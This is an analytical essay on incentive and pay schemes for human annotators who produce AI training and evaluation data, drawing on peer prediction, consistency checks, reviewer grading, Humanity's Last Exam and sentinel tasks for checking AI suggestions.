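Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose checking a random share of reports against a trusted person's evaluation and paying a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that, under fairly natural conditions, using peer prediction to pay for the unchecked reports would require at least as many checks, for every peer-prediction rule they knew of.

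For example, suppose the payer multiplies rewards by $1, and judging a pair carefully takes effort that an annotator values at 6 cents. Suppose also that the longer reply is better in exactly half the pairs and that the trusted person is always right. On a checked pair, the payer uses the same kind of rule to compare the annotator's answer with the trusted one. On average, a careful annotator then earns 80 − 50 = 30 cents, and one who always picks the longer reply earns nothing.

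With fixed pay for unchecked pairs, care is worthwhile once the payer checks 20% of the work, whatever the other annotators do, since 20% of 30 cents is 6 cents. If the payer instead uses the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule for unchecked pairs, annotators earn 50 cents per unchecked pair when they all go by length and 18 cents when they are all careful. The payer then has to check about 61% of pairs before annotators are better off all being careful. If they already all go by length, the payer has to check 70% before one annotator gains by switching to careful work while the others don't.

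This argument is theoretical, although its authors report that a similar system worked well for three years in a large university class. They also assume that rewards cost the payer nothing, which is more realistic for course grades than for wages. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed checks against known answers as too wasteful at the scale required. Checking 20% of a million pairs would be expensive, but the vendor would need to check only 4% if it offered more for each checked pair, using a multiplier of $5.

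### Later replies to the problem of cheap signals

Another approach is to ignore agreement that can be explained by a known signal that workers can get with little effort. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to workers who copy their answers from a language model. The payer collects labels from language models, then measures how closely workers' answers are related after accounting for these labels. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reliably detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets.

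A payer could handle length similarly by applying the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule separately to pairs of replies where the longer one comes first and pairs where it comes second. Within each group, annotators who always choose the longer reply always give the same answer, so they earn nothing. The two careful annotators still earn 0.18 per item if length is unrelated to quality, and about 0.15 if the longer reply is better 70% of the time. But the payer can only correct for signals it has thought of. If it corrects for length, annotators may still agree by favouring replies with bullet points.

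*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) also uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The classical proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs, and the paper shows that a large and diverse group can make this assumption unnecessary. That would be useful with human annotators too, since their beliefs differ, but it would not by itself stop them from coordinating on a superficial feature such as which reply is longer.

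Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules for paying people when the true answer is unavailable. He found the evidence that these rules make people more truthful "limited and generally weak", and he doesn't yet recommend using them in practice. Most are so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay, which gives them little reason to respond to the incentive.

He considers one set of experiments, by Karger and colleagues, very promising. In one, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts. Some learned that they would earn most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Their own forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no incentive. However, the original idea was to compare two groups of ordinary participants, so the experiment is better evidence about comparing people with trusted experts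 than with their peers.

### Agreement with the payer's own staff

AI companies have chosen annotators by comparing their judgements with those of trusted people. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model designed to follow instructions. They selected contractors using several tests, one of which measured how well applicants' rankings of a model's answers agreed with the researchers' own.

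An applicant has good reason to be careful during such a test, but less reason once she is hired. Dasgupta and Ghosh raise this worry about students who must grade a few sample essays accurately before they can grade their classmates' work. A payer can keep comparing annotators' answers with those of staff after hiring, but Liu and colleagues show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that this comparison is surprisingly uninformative when annotators are labelling preferences.

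In their model, where η is again the share of pairs that an annotator judges carefully, the chance that she agrees with an expert on a given pair is

½ + ½·c·η, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½).

Here p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first reply, and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. If both are 95%, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who picks at random. If both are 60%, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, and the expert would need a very large number of pairs to distinguish careful work from random picking.

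On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, reliably assessing an annotator would take roughly 100 to 500 checked pairs, even with an ideal test. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company assesses her weekly, experts would have to redo roughly 10% to 50% of her work, which could remove much of the benefit of hiring annotators instead of experts.

Comparing annotators' choices with those of staff can also penalise careful judgement. Suppose an annotator has a 30% chance of preferring the first of two replies and a staff expert has an 80% chance. If the annotator judges carefully, they will agree 38% of the time. If she flips a coin, they will agree 50% of the time, and if she guesses what the expert wants, she can do even better.

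This may be acceptable if the company wants annotators to apply its own policy, for example on which dangerous requests a chatbot should refuse. An annotator who disagrees with the policy is supposed to set her own view aside. But if the company wants to know what the public prefers, selecting people who agree with its staff will mislead it.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency monitoring as an alternative. The payer shows an annotator some pairs twice, without telling her which, and counts how often she makes the same choice. The payer compares her only with herself, so she isn't penalised for unusual tastes, and the payer doesn't need an expert.

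When she picks at random, her two choices match half the time. When she is careful, they usually match, but she may still change her mind with probability δ/2. Her overall chance of giving the same answer twice is therefore

½ + ½·(1 − δ)·η.

If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful gives the same answer 95% of the time. The rate falls to 72.5% for one who is careful on half the pairs and to 50% for one who is never careful.

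The number of pairs needed for a given precision depends on how strongly care affects the agreement rate. This strength is 1 − δ for self-consistency and the average value of c for expert checks. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the strength, so if δ is 0.1 and c averages 0.3, expert checks need about (0.9/0.3)² = 9 times as many pairs as self-consistency.

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods using real preference datasets. Self-consistency made fewer errors over a wide range of sample sizes, especially in the PKU dataset, where most pairs were close calls. But they assumed various values for δ instead of measuring how often careful people changed their minds, and they largely used AI models to estimate people's preferences. The comparison therefore shows only that the method could work well if careful annotators are consistent.

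The method also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer reply gives the same answer every time and so scores 100%, compared with 95% for the careful annotator in the example. A consistency bonus would therefore pay her more.

A payer can catch some annotators who follow a fixed rule by changing a pair of replies before showing it to them again. If the payer swaps the order, an annotator who always picks the first reply will contradict herself. The payer could also pad the shorter reply with harmless text until it is the longer one, which would expose an annotator who chooses by length. The padding test is less reliable, because a careful annotator might dislike the padding and change her choice too.

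In two preference datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic, leaning in particular directions rather than varying at random. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A vendor that pays or keeps annotators based on consistency could therefore change the conclusions its client draws from the data.

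Ghafouri and colleagues treat inconsistency as a sign that the answers may not be genuine preferences. That seems right for an annotator who hasn't read the replies, but one who reads both carefully and finds them equally good may also choose differently the second time. Liu and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish her from someone who answers at random. A consistency bonus gives her a reason to write down her earlier answers or choose by a simple rule. The payer could avoid some of this by letting her report no preference.

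### Keeping honest minority views

James argues that disagreement between annotators is not just noise, and cites research in which models learned better from the data when they took account of individual annotators' perspectives. A payer that wants to use disagreement this way has to avoid paying annotators less when they disagree.

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, a form of peer prediction from 2004, comes closest to doing this. Each person answers and predicts how others will answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

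Suppose 30% of annotators prefer a gentle reply and 70% a direct one, but everyone predicted a split of 20% to 80%. The rule scores an answer by the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. Annotators who chose the gentle reply get ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, and those who chose the direct one get ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. Annotators get a separate score for how accurate their predictions were.

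There is some evidence that the method works. John, Loewenstein and Prelec used it in an anonymous survey of psychologists, who admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did. However, the method guarantees honesty only when a very large number of people answer each question. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this impractical for crowdsourcing, because each additional answer costs money. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for small groups, but it lets everyone earn the maximum by always giving the same answer.

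A vendor can protect minority views more simply by dividing the task. Two careful annotators should agree on whether a condolence letter gets the dead person's name right, so the vendor can reasonably pay them for agreeing on that. It can pay a fixed rate for their opinions on which letter is kinder.

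## Paying by reviewers' grades, or by tests the work must pass

An annotator may spend three hours writing an ideal answer to a tax question, and any two tax lawyers would answer it differently. The payer has no answer key to check the answer against, and learns little from comparing it with a colleague's. The payer therefore has to judge the finished text, either by asking someone to grade it or by setting a test it must pass.

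In both cases, what the annotator gains by doing good work instead of work that only looks good is

bonus × (chance that good work passes − chance that work that only looks good passes).

The bonus for passing review can be money or the value of staying on a well-paid project. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of answers the annotator has fact-checked, and 80% of answers that are just as tidy but unchecked. With a $50 bonus, checking an answer raises her expected bonus by only $5. If checking takes an hour that she values at $20, the payer has to raise the bonus to $200, or find a reviewer who still passes 90% of the checked answers but only 50% of the unchecked ones.

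### From writer to reviewer to client

The feature that 凤凰网 carried draws on interviews with more than 30 workers in different roles. Some write rubrics (lists of criteria that a good answer should meet), and others grade those rubrics. Others write ideal answers or use the rubrics to score a chatbot's answers. On the most elaborate projects, a team of professionals invents a company's emails, meeting notes and forecasts, sometimes more than a hundred files, and a second team uses them to set tasks for a model.

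Since the reviewers are workers too, the vendor has to decide what to pay them for. A reviewer who earns a fixed sum per review can earn more by skimming. If she earns extra for each fault she finds, she has a reason to report faults that don't matter. The vendor could instead pay her when the client accepts work she passed, but that would teach her to predict what the client accepts, and if the client checks only length and layout, she will check only those too.

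A rubric can help a reviewer who knows less than the writer. For the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure, it might give five points for naming the interaction, three for the right maximum dose and two for advising the patient to ask a pharmacist. A reviewer who could not have written the answer can still check whether it names the interaction. The rubric helps less with a point that its author forgot, and it doesn't help at all if it lists the wrong dose.

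So it matters who writes the rubric. On Katya's first project, the same person wrote the question, the ideal answer and the criteria. If she had got the dose wrong, the mistake would probably have appeared in both the answer and the rubric, and the answer would have earned full marks. A second pharmacist who wrote the rubric without seeing the answer would be more likely to expose the error.

Computers can apply criteria much more cheaply than people, but they also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automatic graders that developers use in training, covers programs that compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, and they accept 86% to 93% of all right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers. The review attributes these errors mostly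 to differences in language, formatting and notation. The figures are for models' answers, but an annotator whose pay depended on such a program would soon learn to copy the expected format.

### Workers' accounts of grades and deadlines

Most of what the public knows about grading at the large vendors comes from workers, who usually speak anonymously because their contracts forbid them to discuss the work. Reporters interviewed the workers they could find, so these accounts don't measure how common each problem is.

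"Victoria", a communications specialist who spoke to bianet, described rubrics that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them. Her colleagues worried openly that a single poorly rated task could get them removed. It isn't clear from her account how often workers were removed for that reason.

A rule that removes annotators after one low rating would punish careful people as well as careless ones. If reviewers wrongly give a low rating to one careful task in 20, a careful annotator has a 64% chance of at least one low rating after 20 tasks. A careless annotator who gets low ratings twice as often has an 88% chance. Both are likely to be removed, so taking care benefits an annotator less than it would if the vendor looked at her average rating.

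Time limits come up even more often than grades. Almost all the workers interviewed for the feature in 凤凰网 said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Katya's third project was nearly the same as her first, but she also had to write requests the model could not handle, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. A retail specialist's time limit on a similar task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

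"Chris", a television writer, said managers threatened to remove people who worked too slowly. He sometimes saw a colleague admit on the project's message board that a task had run over the time limit, and the next day the colleague was gone. He began switching off the monitoring software while he read the instructions so that he would seem faster. When he reached the limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay.

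An hourly rate with a time limit works much like a fixed price per task. A worker who needs eight hours for a task with a limit of three and a half is paid for 44% of her time. Any extra time she spends checking a fact is unpaid, and the finished answer looks the same to the reviewer whether or not she checked. The vendor's records also leave out the unpaid hours, so workers appear to finish in three and a half. A manager who relies on those records may conclude that the limit is fair, or that it could be lower.

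TechEquity and CWA's survey of American data workers suggests that the problem affects more than a few people. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. However, the survey's sponsors campaign for these workers, and it recorded workers' opinions about deadlines, not the accuracy of their work.

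According to 凤凰网, the company says it needs the monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. This explains why the company times the work, but not how it decides how long a task should take. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time spent waiting for tasks, though a settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

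None of this shows whether grades improve the work. To judge that, an outsider would need the grades, the pay and an independent assessment of the same answers, and vendors have little reason to publish all three. Researchers who pay for written work have been more open than vendors.

### Summary writers who ranked one another

In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) paid writers for 2,000 summaries of science fiction stories to use in testing AI systems. Four writers read each story and answered the same five questions about it, in 75 to 500 words per answer. Each writer then ranked the other three writers' answers, marked mistakes and suggested improvements. The writers received this feedback between batches of work.

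The four writers made good reviewers because they had just read the story. A stranger would have needed 20 to 40 minutes to read it before they could notice that a summary left out an important plot turn. The writers reviewed all 15 answers in 20 to 30 minutes.

Freelancers from the website Upwork earned $13 for writing about each story and $8 for reviewing. For each question, the researchers combined the reviewers' rankings and paid writers bonuses of $2.50 for first place, $1.25 for second, 75 cents for third and 50 cents for fourth. A writer's bonuses across the five questions could range from $2.50 to $12.50. Including the bonus for reviewing, pay averaged about $33 per story, 41% of it for reviewing.

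Ranking people against each other keeps the total cost fixed, but it also gives a writer a reason to mark down her closest rival. If that moved her from second place to first, she would gain $1.25. Wang and colleagues made this risky by paying reviewers 50 cents for each pair of answers they ranked in the same order as the combined ranking. Putting the best rival last instead of first could cost a reviewer $1, and she couldn't be sure it would move her up.

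Reviewers agreed with the combined ranking on 76% of pairs, but this is weaker evidence of careful reviewing than it appears, because each reviewer's own ranking seems to have been part of the combined one. If the researchers averaged the ranks, four reviewers ranking at random would each agree with the result on about 65% of pairs, not the 50% expected if their own rankings were left out. A payer could fix this by comparing each reviewer's ranking only with the others'.

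The summaries were good. In a separate evaluation, four of the freelancers who had written for the project gave 100 of them an average overall score of 91 out of 100, compared with 28 for the better of two AI systems. Those systems were weak even by the standards of 2022. The raters did not rate their own work, but they shared the standards by which they had earned their bonuses.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the bonuses caused this quality. They had hired only the best third of applicants after a paid trial, and the written feedback may have helped too. They also employed students at a flat $20 an hour, because the students' contracts ruled out bonuses. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of the bonuses, since the students were younger, less experienced and hired through a different process.

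The study does include a useful test of automatic graders such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with summaries written by other people. Across 300 summaries by people and machines, five such measures had correlations with human ratings of 0.43 to 0.69. Among the 100 summaries written by people, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.14, and all five could be due to chance.

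The measures could distinguish people's writing from that of poor machines, but not a good writer's work from a mediocre one's. A payer that tested a grader on the mixed set of human and machine writing might well trust it, then award its writers bonuses almost at random. Today's language models may grade better than ROUGE did, but a payer should check this by testing them on work by the people whose pay will depend on the grade.

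### Judges who know less than the writer

Clients often buy expert work because they lack the expertise themselves. In a talk on this problem, Stuhlmüller imagines someone asking experts whether to have laser eye surgery. The experts care only about the score she will give their answers. One advises against it because of the risk of complications, while another recommends it because it will save her money over ten years. Both answers sound sensible, and she can't tell which is better.

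He proposes breaking the question into parts that she can judge. She may not know whether surgery is wise, but she can read a clinical trial and tell which of two summaries of it is accurate. If the experts expect her to check such details, they have a reason to get them right, and she can use the answers to these smaller questions to work towards answering the larger one.

Stuhlmüller's organisation, Ought (2020), tested the idea with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example, that the film took a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert supported this claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how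 likely it was to be valid. Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the main claim judged 20 of 51 claims correctly, no better than guessing. With the full arguments, they accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. However, Ought had seen the data before it chose the pass mark that gave this result. With another plausible pass mark, judges would have accepted 12 of 24 true claims and 9 of 25 false ones.

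If a payer gave an expert $10 for every claim that the judges accepted, an honest expert would earn $3.77 more per claim than a dishonest one under the first pass mark, but only $1.40 more under the second. An expert who had to work much harder to find a true claim than to make up a false one might decide that the extra money wasn't worth the effort.

The judges accepted 9 false claims, and for 8 of them they failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a film reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which could not show that evidence was missing.

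An annotator's answer can have the same fault. Its ten references may all exist and concern the right drug, yet none may support the dose it gives. A reviewer who checks only that the references are real will pass the answer. To catch the fault, she has to check whether they support the dose, which is harder to do quickly.

Ought measured how well judges could tell true claims from false ones, not how pay affected the experts. In related experiments that Stuhlmüller describes, one expert earned a reward for fooling the judge, while the honest expert was only asked to be accurate. He said the honest expert should also earn a reward in the long run. The results are still useful to a payer because they measure the gap between the two pass rates, which determines what a bonus can achieve.

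### Questions that careful readers can answer and hurried readers cannot

Sometimes a payer can replace the reviewer's opinion with a test. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) needed multiple-choice questions that a reader could answer only by understanding a long story or article. They hired 22 freelance writers to write them and had other people try to answer each question under two sets of conditions.

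Five people had 45 seconds to answer each question and could see the text for 40 of those seconds, enough to skim it or search for a keyword. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. The question's writer earned a bonus if most of the hurried readers got it wrong and the careful readers got it right.

The surest way for a writer to earn the bonus was to write a question that was both hard and fair. She could make the hurried readers fail by marking a wrong answer as correct, or by asking something so vague that any answer would do, but the careful readers would then disagree with her or with each other, and she would earn no bonus. An easy question would satisfy the careful readers, but the hurried readers would also get it right, so that wouldn't earn the bonus either.

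The test also depended on the hurried readers' effort, because every question looks hard if they don't try. Pang and colleagues paid them $2.25 for ten questions, plus 20 cents for each right answer, and wrote one of every ten questions themselves to check that the readers were trying. The hurried readers got about half the questions right, twice the rate expected from guessing. Careful readers earned $6.50 for 20 questions, plus 50 cents for each one on which they agreed with the majority about both the answer and whether the question was clear. Pang and colleagues dropped any careful reader whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round.

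The writers produced 7,620 questions, and 88% of them passed the careful readers' check. For about half of those, most of the hurried readers gave the wrong answer. New readers' majority answer was right on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions. Each question cost $9.10 in all, and the writers earned an average of just over $21 an hour, including bonuses. As with SQuALITY, no group of writers received flat pay, so the effect of the bonus can't be separated from that of the rest of the process.

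The researchers wanted questions that required understanding the whole text, but the bonus rewarded any question whose answer a person could not find in 45 seconds. A writer could earn it by asking about a small detail that was hard to search for. Careful readers thought that 26% of the hard questions required at least a third of the text, only slightly more than the 22% of easy ones.

Selecting for failure also let in a few more doubtful questions. The new readers' majority answer differed from the official answer on 11% of the hard questions and 3% of the easy ones. Some of those readers presumably made mistakes because the questions were hard, but others may have found ambiguities.

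GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, used a similar rule based on expertise instead of time. Question writers earned bonuses when experts in the field answered correctly and non-experts failed. This suits a question in organic chemistry, where no passage contains the answer and people fail because they lack knowledge rather than time. The payer needs experts who have not seen the writer's answer, because those who have may persuade themselves that it is right.

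### Humanity's Last Exam

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also paid people to write hard questions, but tested only whether the best AI models failed to answer them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI wanted 2,500 such questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone whose question they accepted a co-author of the paper.

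A question with a short written answer went to reviewers only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers and selected reviewers made the final choice. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that a question is not necessarily good just because models get it wrong.

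However, the reviewers did not have to confirm that an answer was right if this would take more than five minutes. One exam question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird's tail. In five minutes, a reviewer can see that the question is precise, that the answer is a single number and that the models got it wrong, but few reviewers could establish whether the number is correct.

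The models' failure can't settle this either. The program that compares answers records a failure both when a model doesn't know the answer to a difficult question and when the model is right and the contributor is wrong, so the organisers can't tell the two cases apart from the result. A contributor who disagrees with every leading model has some reason to check her answer, but the prize encourages her to see the disagreement as a success.

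Even if every contributor is honest, this rule can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key. The models fail on 15% of the questions with a correct key and, for simplicity, on all those with a wrong key. Independent experts then try the questions the models failed. They confirm the key for 95% of the questions where it is correct and, by mistake, for 10% of those where it is wrong.

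| Of 1,000 questions submitted | At the start | After models fail | After an independent expert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer key | 950 | about 143 | about 135 |
| Wrong answer key | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Share with a wrong key | 5% | 26% | under 4% |

These numbers are invented, but they imply that about 19% of attempts would defeat the models, close to the rate in Humanity's Last Exam. The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models failed on only 5% of the sound questions, just over half of the questions they failed would have a wrong answer key.

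In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also pointed out that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

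Phan and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had audited two samples of 300 questions, removing or revising doubtful types of question after the first, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. They considered that rule close to FutureHouse's method.

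They gave several reasons for requiring more than one expert. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some contributors had based questions on their own experiments, so reviewers could not verify those questions by searching the literature. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option, not a perfect one. Phan and colleagues also noted that doctors often disagree about difficult medical questions.

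These are fair objections to treating every contradicted answer as an error. A published paper can be wrong, and a contributor who has done the experiment may know better. But the authors' own estimate of 15.4% is still high for an exam whose questions are supposed to have a single, unambiguous answer. At that rate, experts would dispute the answers to about 385 of the 2,500 questions. The best model at the time of release scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, which is lower than the estimated share of disputed answers.

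*HLE-Verified* (2026) later checked the exam item by item and corrected many of the errors. The corrections raised models' accuracy by an average of 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the original question or answer had been wrong, which suggests that models had been failing some questions because the questions were faulty. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that found a similar problem elsewhere. Of the answers it collected that a model had supposedly got wrong, 16.4% were right.

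The requirement that models fail very likely increased the proportion of errors, because it removed a much larger share of the sound questions than of the unsound ones. But this evidence does not prove that the prizes caused the errors. Nobody asked the same contributors to write equally difficult questions without the requirement, and questions at the edge of human knowledge would contain some mistakes under any rule. It is not known whether the money also made contributors less careful. Their names appear on the questions, which gives them another reason to be right.

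Vendors now buy a lot of work on similar terms. According to 凤凰网, AI companies sometimes want rubrics only for problems that their models can't yet solve, so workers have to write requests that make a model fail. A contractor who has three and a half hours to do this may find it quicker to write an unclear request or a faulty criterion than to find a real weakness in the model. In either case, the reviewer will see only that the model failed, unless someone else attempts the task.

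After releasing the exam, Phan and colleagues ran a "bug bounty", a scheme that rewards people for reporting mistakes, and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. Such checks can lead to corrections, but by then the contributors have received their prizes.

Doing the check first would have been expensive. Having two experts each spend an hour on every one of the 2,500 chosen questions, at $100 an hour, would have cost $500,000, as much as all the prizes. It would also have given contributors more reason to get their answers right. Suppose a contributor whose question is in line for $500 could spend a day making sure of her answer. If a five-minute review passes right and wrong answers equally often, the prize gives her no reason to do so. If experts confirm 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, being right raises her expected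 prize by $425, from $50 to $475.

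## When annotators work with AI

Labelling platforms often show annotators an AI system's answer and ask them to correct it. For example, a model draws boxes round the pedestrians in a photograph, and the annotator moves any misplaced boxes. Other annotators consult a chatbot without permission. In both cases, an annotator can submit the AI's answer without checking it. Payers can design the pay around suggestions they supplied, but they may not know when annotators use AI in secret.

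### Why more reliable AI makes checking more expensive

In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, annotators find mistakes in its answers less often, and the payer has to offer them more to keep looking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the problem with a simple model. The AI's suggestion is wrong with probability p, and the annotator chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking it, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, e is also her chance of correcting a wrong suggestion, and the effort costs her e²/2. Her answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and she misses it, so her accuracy is

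1 − p(1 − e).

If the payer offers R for each correct answer, a little more effort raises the annotator's expected pay at the rate R·p and her cost at the rate e, so she chooses e = R·p. To get an effort of 0.5, the payer has to offer R = 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Expected pay per item | AI errors corrected per 1,000 items | Pay per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
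| 20% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

The annotator's effort costs her only 0.125 per item in every row. When the AI is wrong on 1% of items, the payer spends nearly all its money on answers the AI would have got right without her.

Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated rules, such as threshold bonuses, random spot checks and ordinary gold questions, have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy. At an AI error rate (p) of 1%, an annotator who makes an effort of 0.5 is right 99.5% of the time, and one who makes no effort is right 99% of the time. Pay has to rise enough over that half a percentage point to make the effort worthwhile. As the AI improves, the gap narrows and moves closer to 100%, so pay has to rise more steeply near the top. For an annotator who cares only about average pay, the minimum cost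 grows at least as fast as log(1/p), which has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

The proof concerns a single pay rule that has to work at every error rate. A payer that knows the error rate can do better by adjusting the rule to it. At 1%, it could pay about 82 for a batch of 100 items if every answer is right, and nothing otherwise. The annotator would again choose an effort of 0.5, but her expected pay would be 49.75 for the whole batch instead of for each item. But she would get nothing 39% of the time despite working as hard as the payer wanted, and the payer would have to verify all 100 answers. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would need batches of about 1,000, so better AI would make checking the annotator more expensive even if her pay stayed the same.

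According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company in this position may reasonably limit its use of AI, accept the AI's occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The company also does better with an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose an AI gets 1% of items wrong, and all its mistakes are on the 5% of items that are handwritten. Its error rate on those is 20%, so the company can get an effort of 0.5 from the annotator by offering 2.5 for each correct handwritten item and nothing for checking the rest. The annotator corrects the same number of mistakes, but the average cost per item falls from 49.75 to about 0.11.

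### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose adding sentinel tasks, on which the AI's suggestion is wrong and the payer already knows the right answer. The annotator earns a bonus, b, for each one she corrects. If a share ρ of the tasks are sentinels and she can't tell which, her best effort on every task is

e = ρ·b.

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, the annotator chooses an effort of 0.5 whether the AI is wrong on 20% of ordinary items or on 0.1%. She corrects half the sentinels, so her expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task. Ordinary gold questions encourage much less checking, because the AI's suggestions on them are usually right and she can pass by accepting them.

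Yin and colleagues also work out the best bonus for a payer that wants to estimate something, such as average approval of a politician, as precisely as its budget allows. In their simple version, which fixes the share of sentinels, the payer should spend as much on expected bonuses as on basic pay. If basic pay is 0.25 per task, a bonus of 10 with 5% sentinels is optimal.

Sentinels keep the annotator's effort from collapsing, but finding rare mistakes is still expensive. If the AI is wrong on 1% of items, the payer pays 50 in bonuses for each real AI error she corrects, and if it is wrong on 0.1%, the payer pays 500. The payer also has to make the sentinels, and it learns nothing new from her answers to them.

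The model also assumes that an annotator never changes a right answer to a wrong one. At an AI error rate of 1% and an effort of 0.5, she corrects about 5 mistakes in every 1,000 items. If she also spoils more than 5 of the 990 correct suggestions, the payer would get better data by accepting every AI suggestion. This is a realistic risk because a bonus for finding mistakes gives her a reason to change anything that looks doubtful. Some of the sentinel budget might be better spent on items where the suggestion is known to be right, with a penalty for changing it.

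Another option is to pay only for correct changes. At an AI error rate of 1%, a bonus of 50 for each real mistake corrected would also produce an effort of 0.5, at the same expected cost of 0.25 per task. But the annotator would earn a bonus only about once in 200 tasks, compared with once in 40 under the sentinel scheme, and someone would have to verify each change she made.

### Whether annotators can spot the sentinels

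All of this depends on sentinels looking like ordinary items. If an annotator can pick them out before checking anything, she will check only those. If she can only guess, her effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely she thinks it is to be a sentinel. With a bonus of 10, an annotator who puts that chance at 4% instead of 5% chooses an effort of 0.4.

The payer can make sentinels by altering the AI's suggestions, for example by moving a box in a photograph. A careful annotator may reasonably ignore a shift of two pixels, but she will notice a box in the sky without looking closely. Yin and colleagues consider real past mistakes, which people have since corrected, harder to recognise than invented ones. However, as the AI improves, its old mistakes may stop resembling its new ones, and the payer will have fewer recent mistakes to use.

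The scheme can still work if planted mistakes are somewhat easier to correct than real ones, as long as they take as much work to find. In proofreading, for instance, most of the effort goes into reading closely, and correcting a mistake usually takes little time.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated annotators. In one simulation, the payer used a fixed budget to estimate approval of messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, using real survey data. In another, it estimated the relationship between two properties of proteins. The sentinel scheme, combined with a method for choosing which items to label, needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same precision in the first simulation and 70% less in the second. It also did better than the alternatives when the simulated annotators responded to bonuses only a quarter to three-quarters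 as strongly as the payer expected.

But the simulated annotators still followed the model's formula for effort, and real ones may not. Under accuracy pay, for example, annotators' effort depends on how often they believe the AI is wrong. An annotator who thinks its error rate is 0.5% when it is really 1% will put in half the effort the payer intended. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies in theory how this kind of misperception affects whether a better AI improves joint work.

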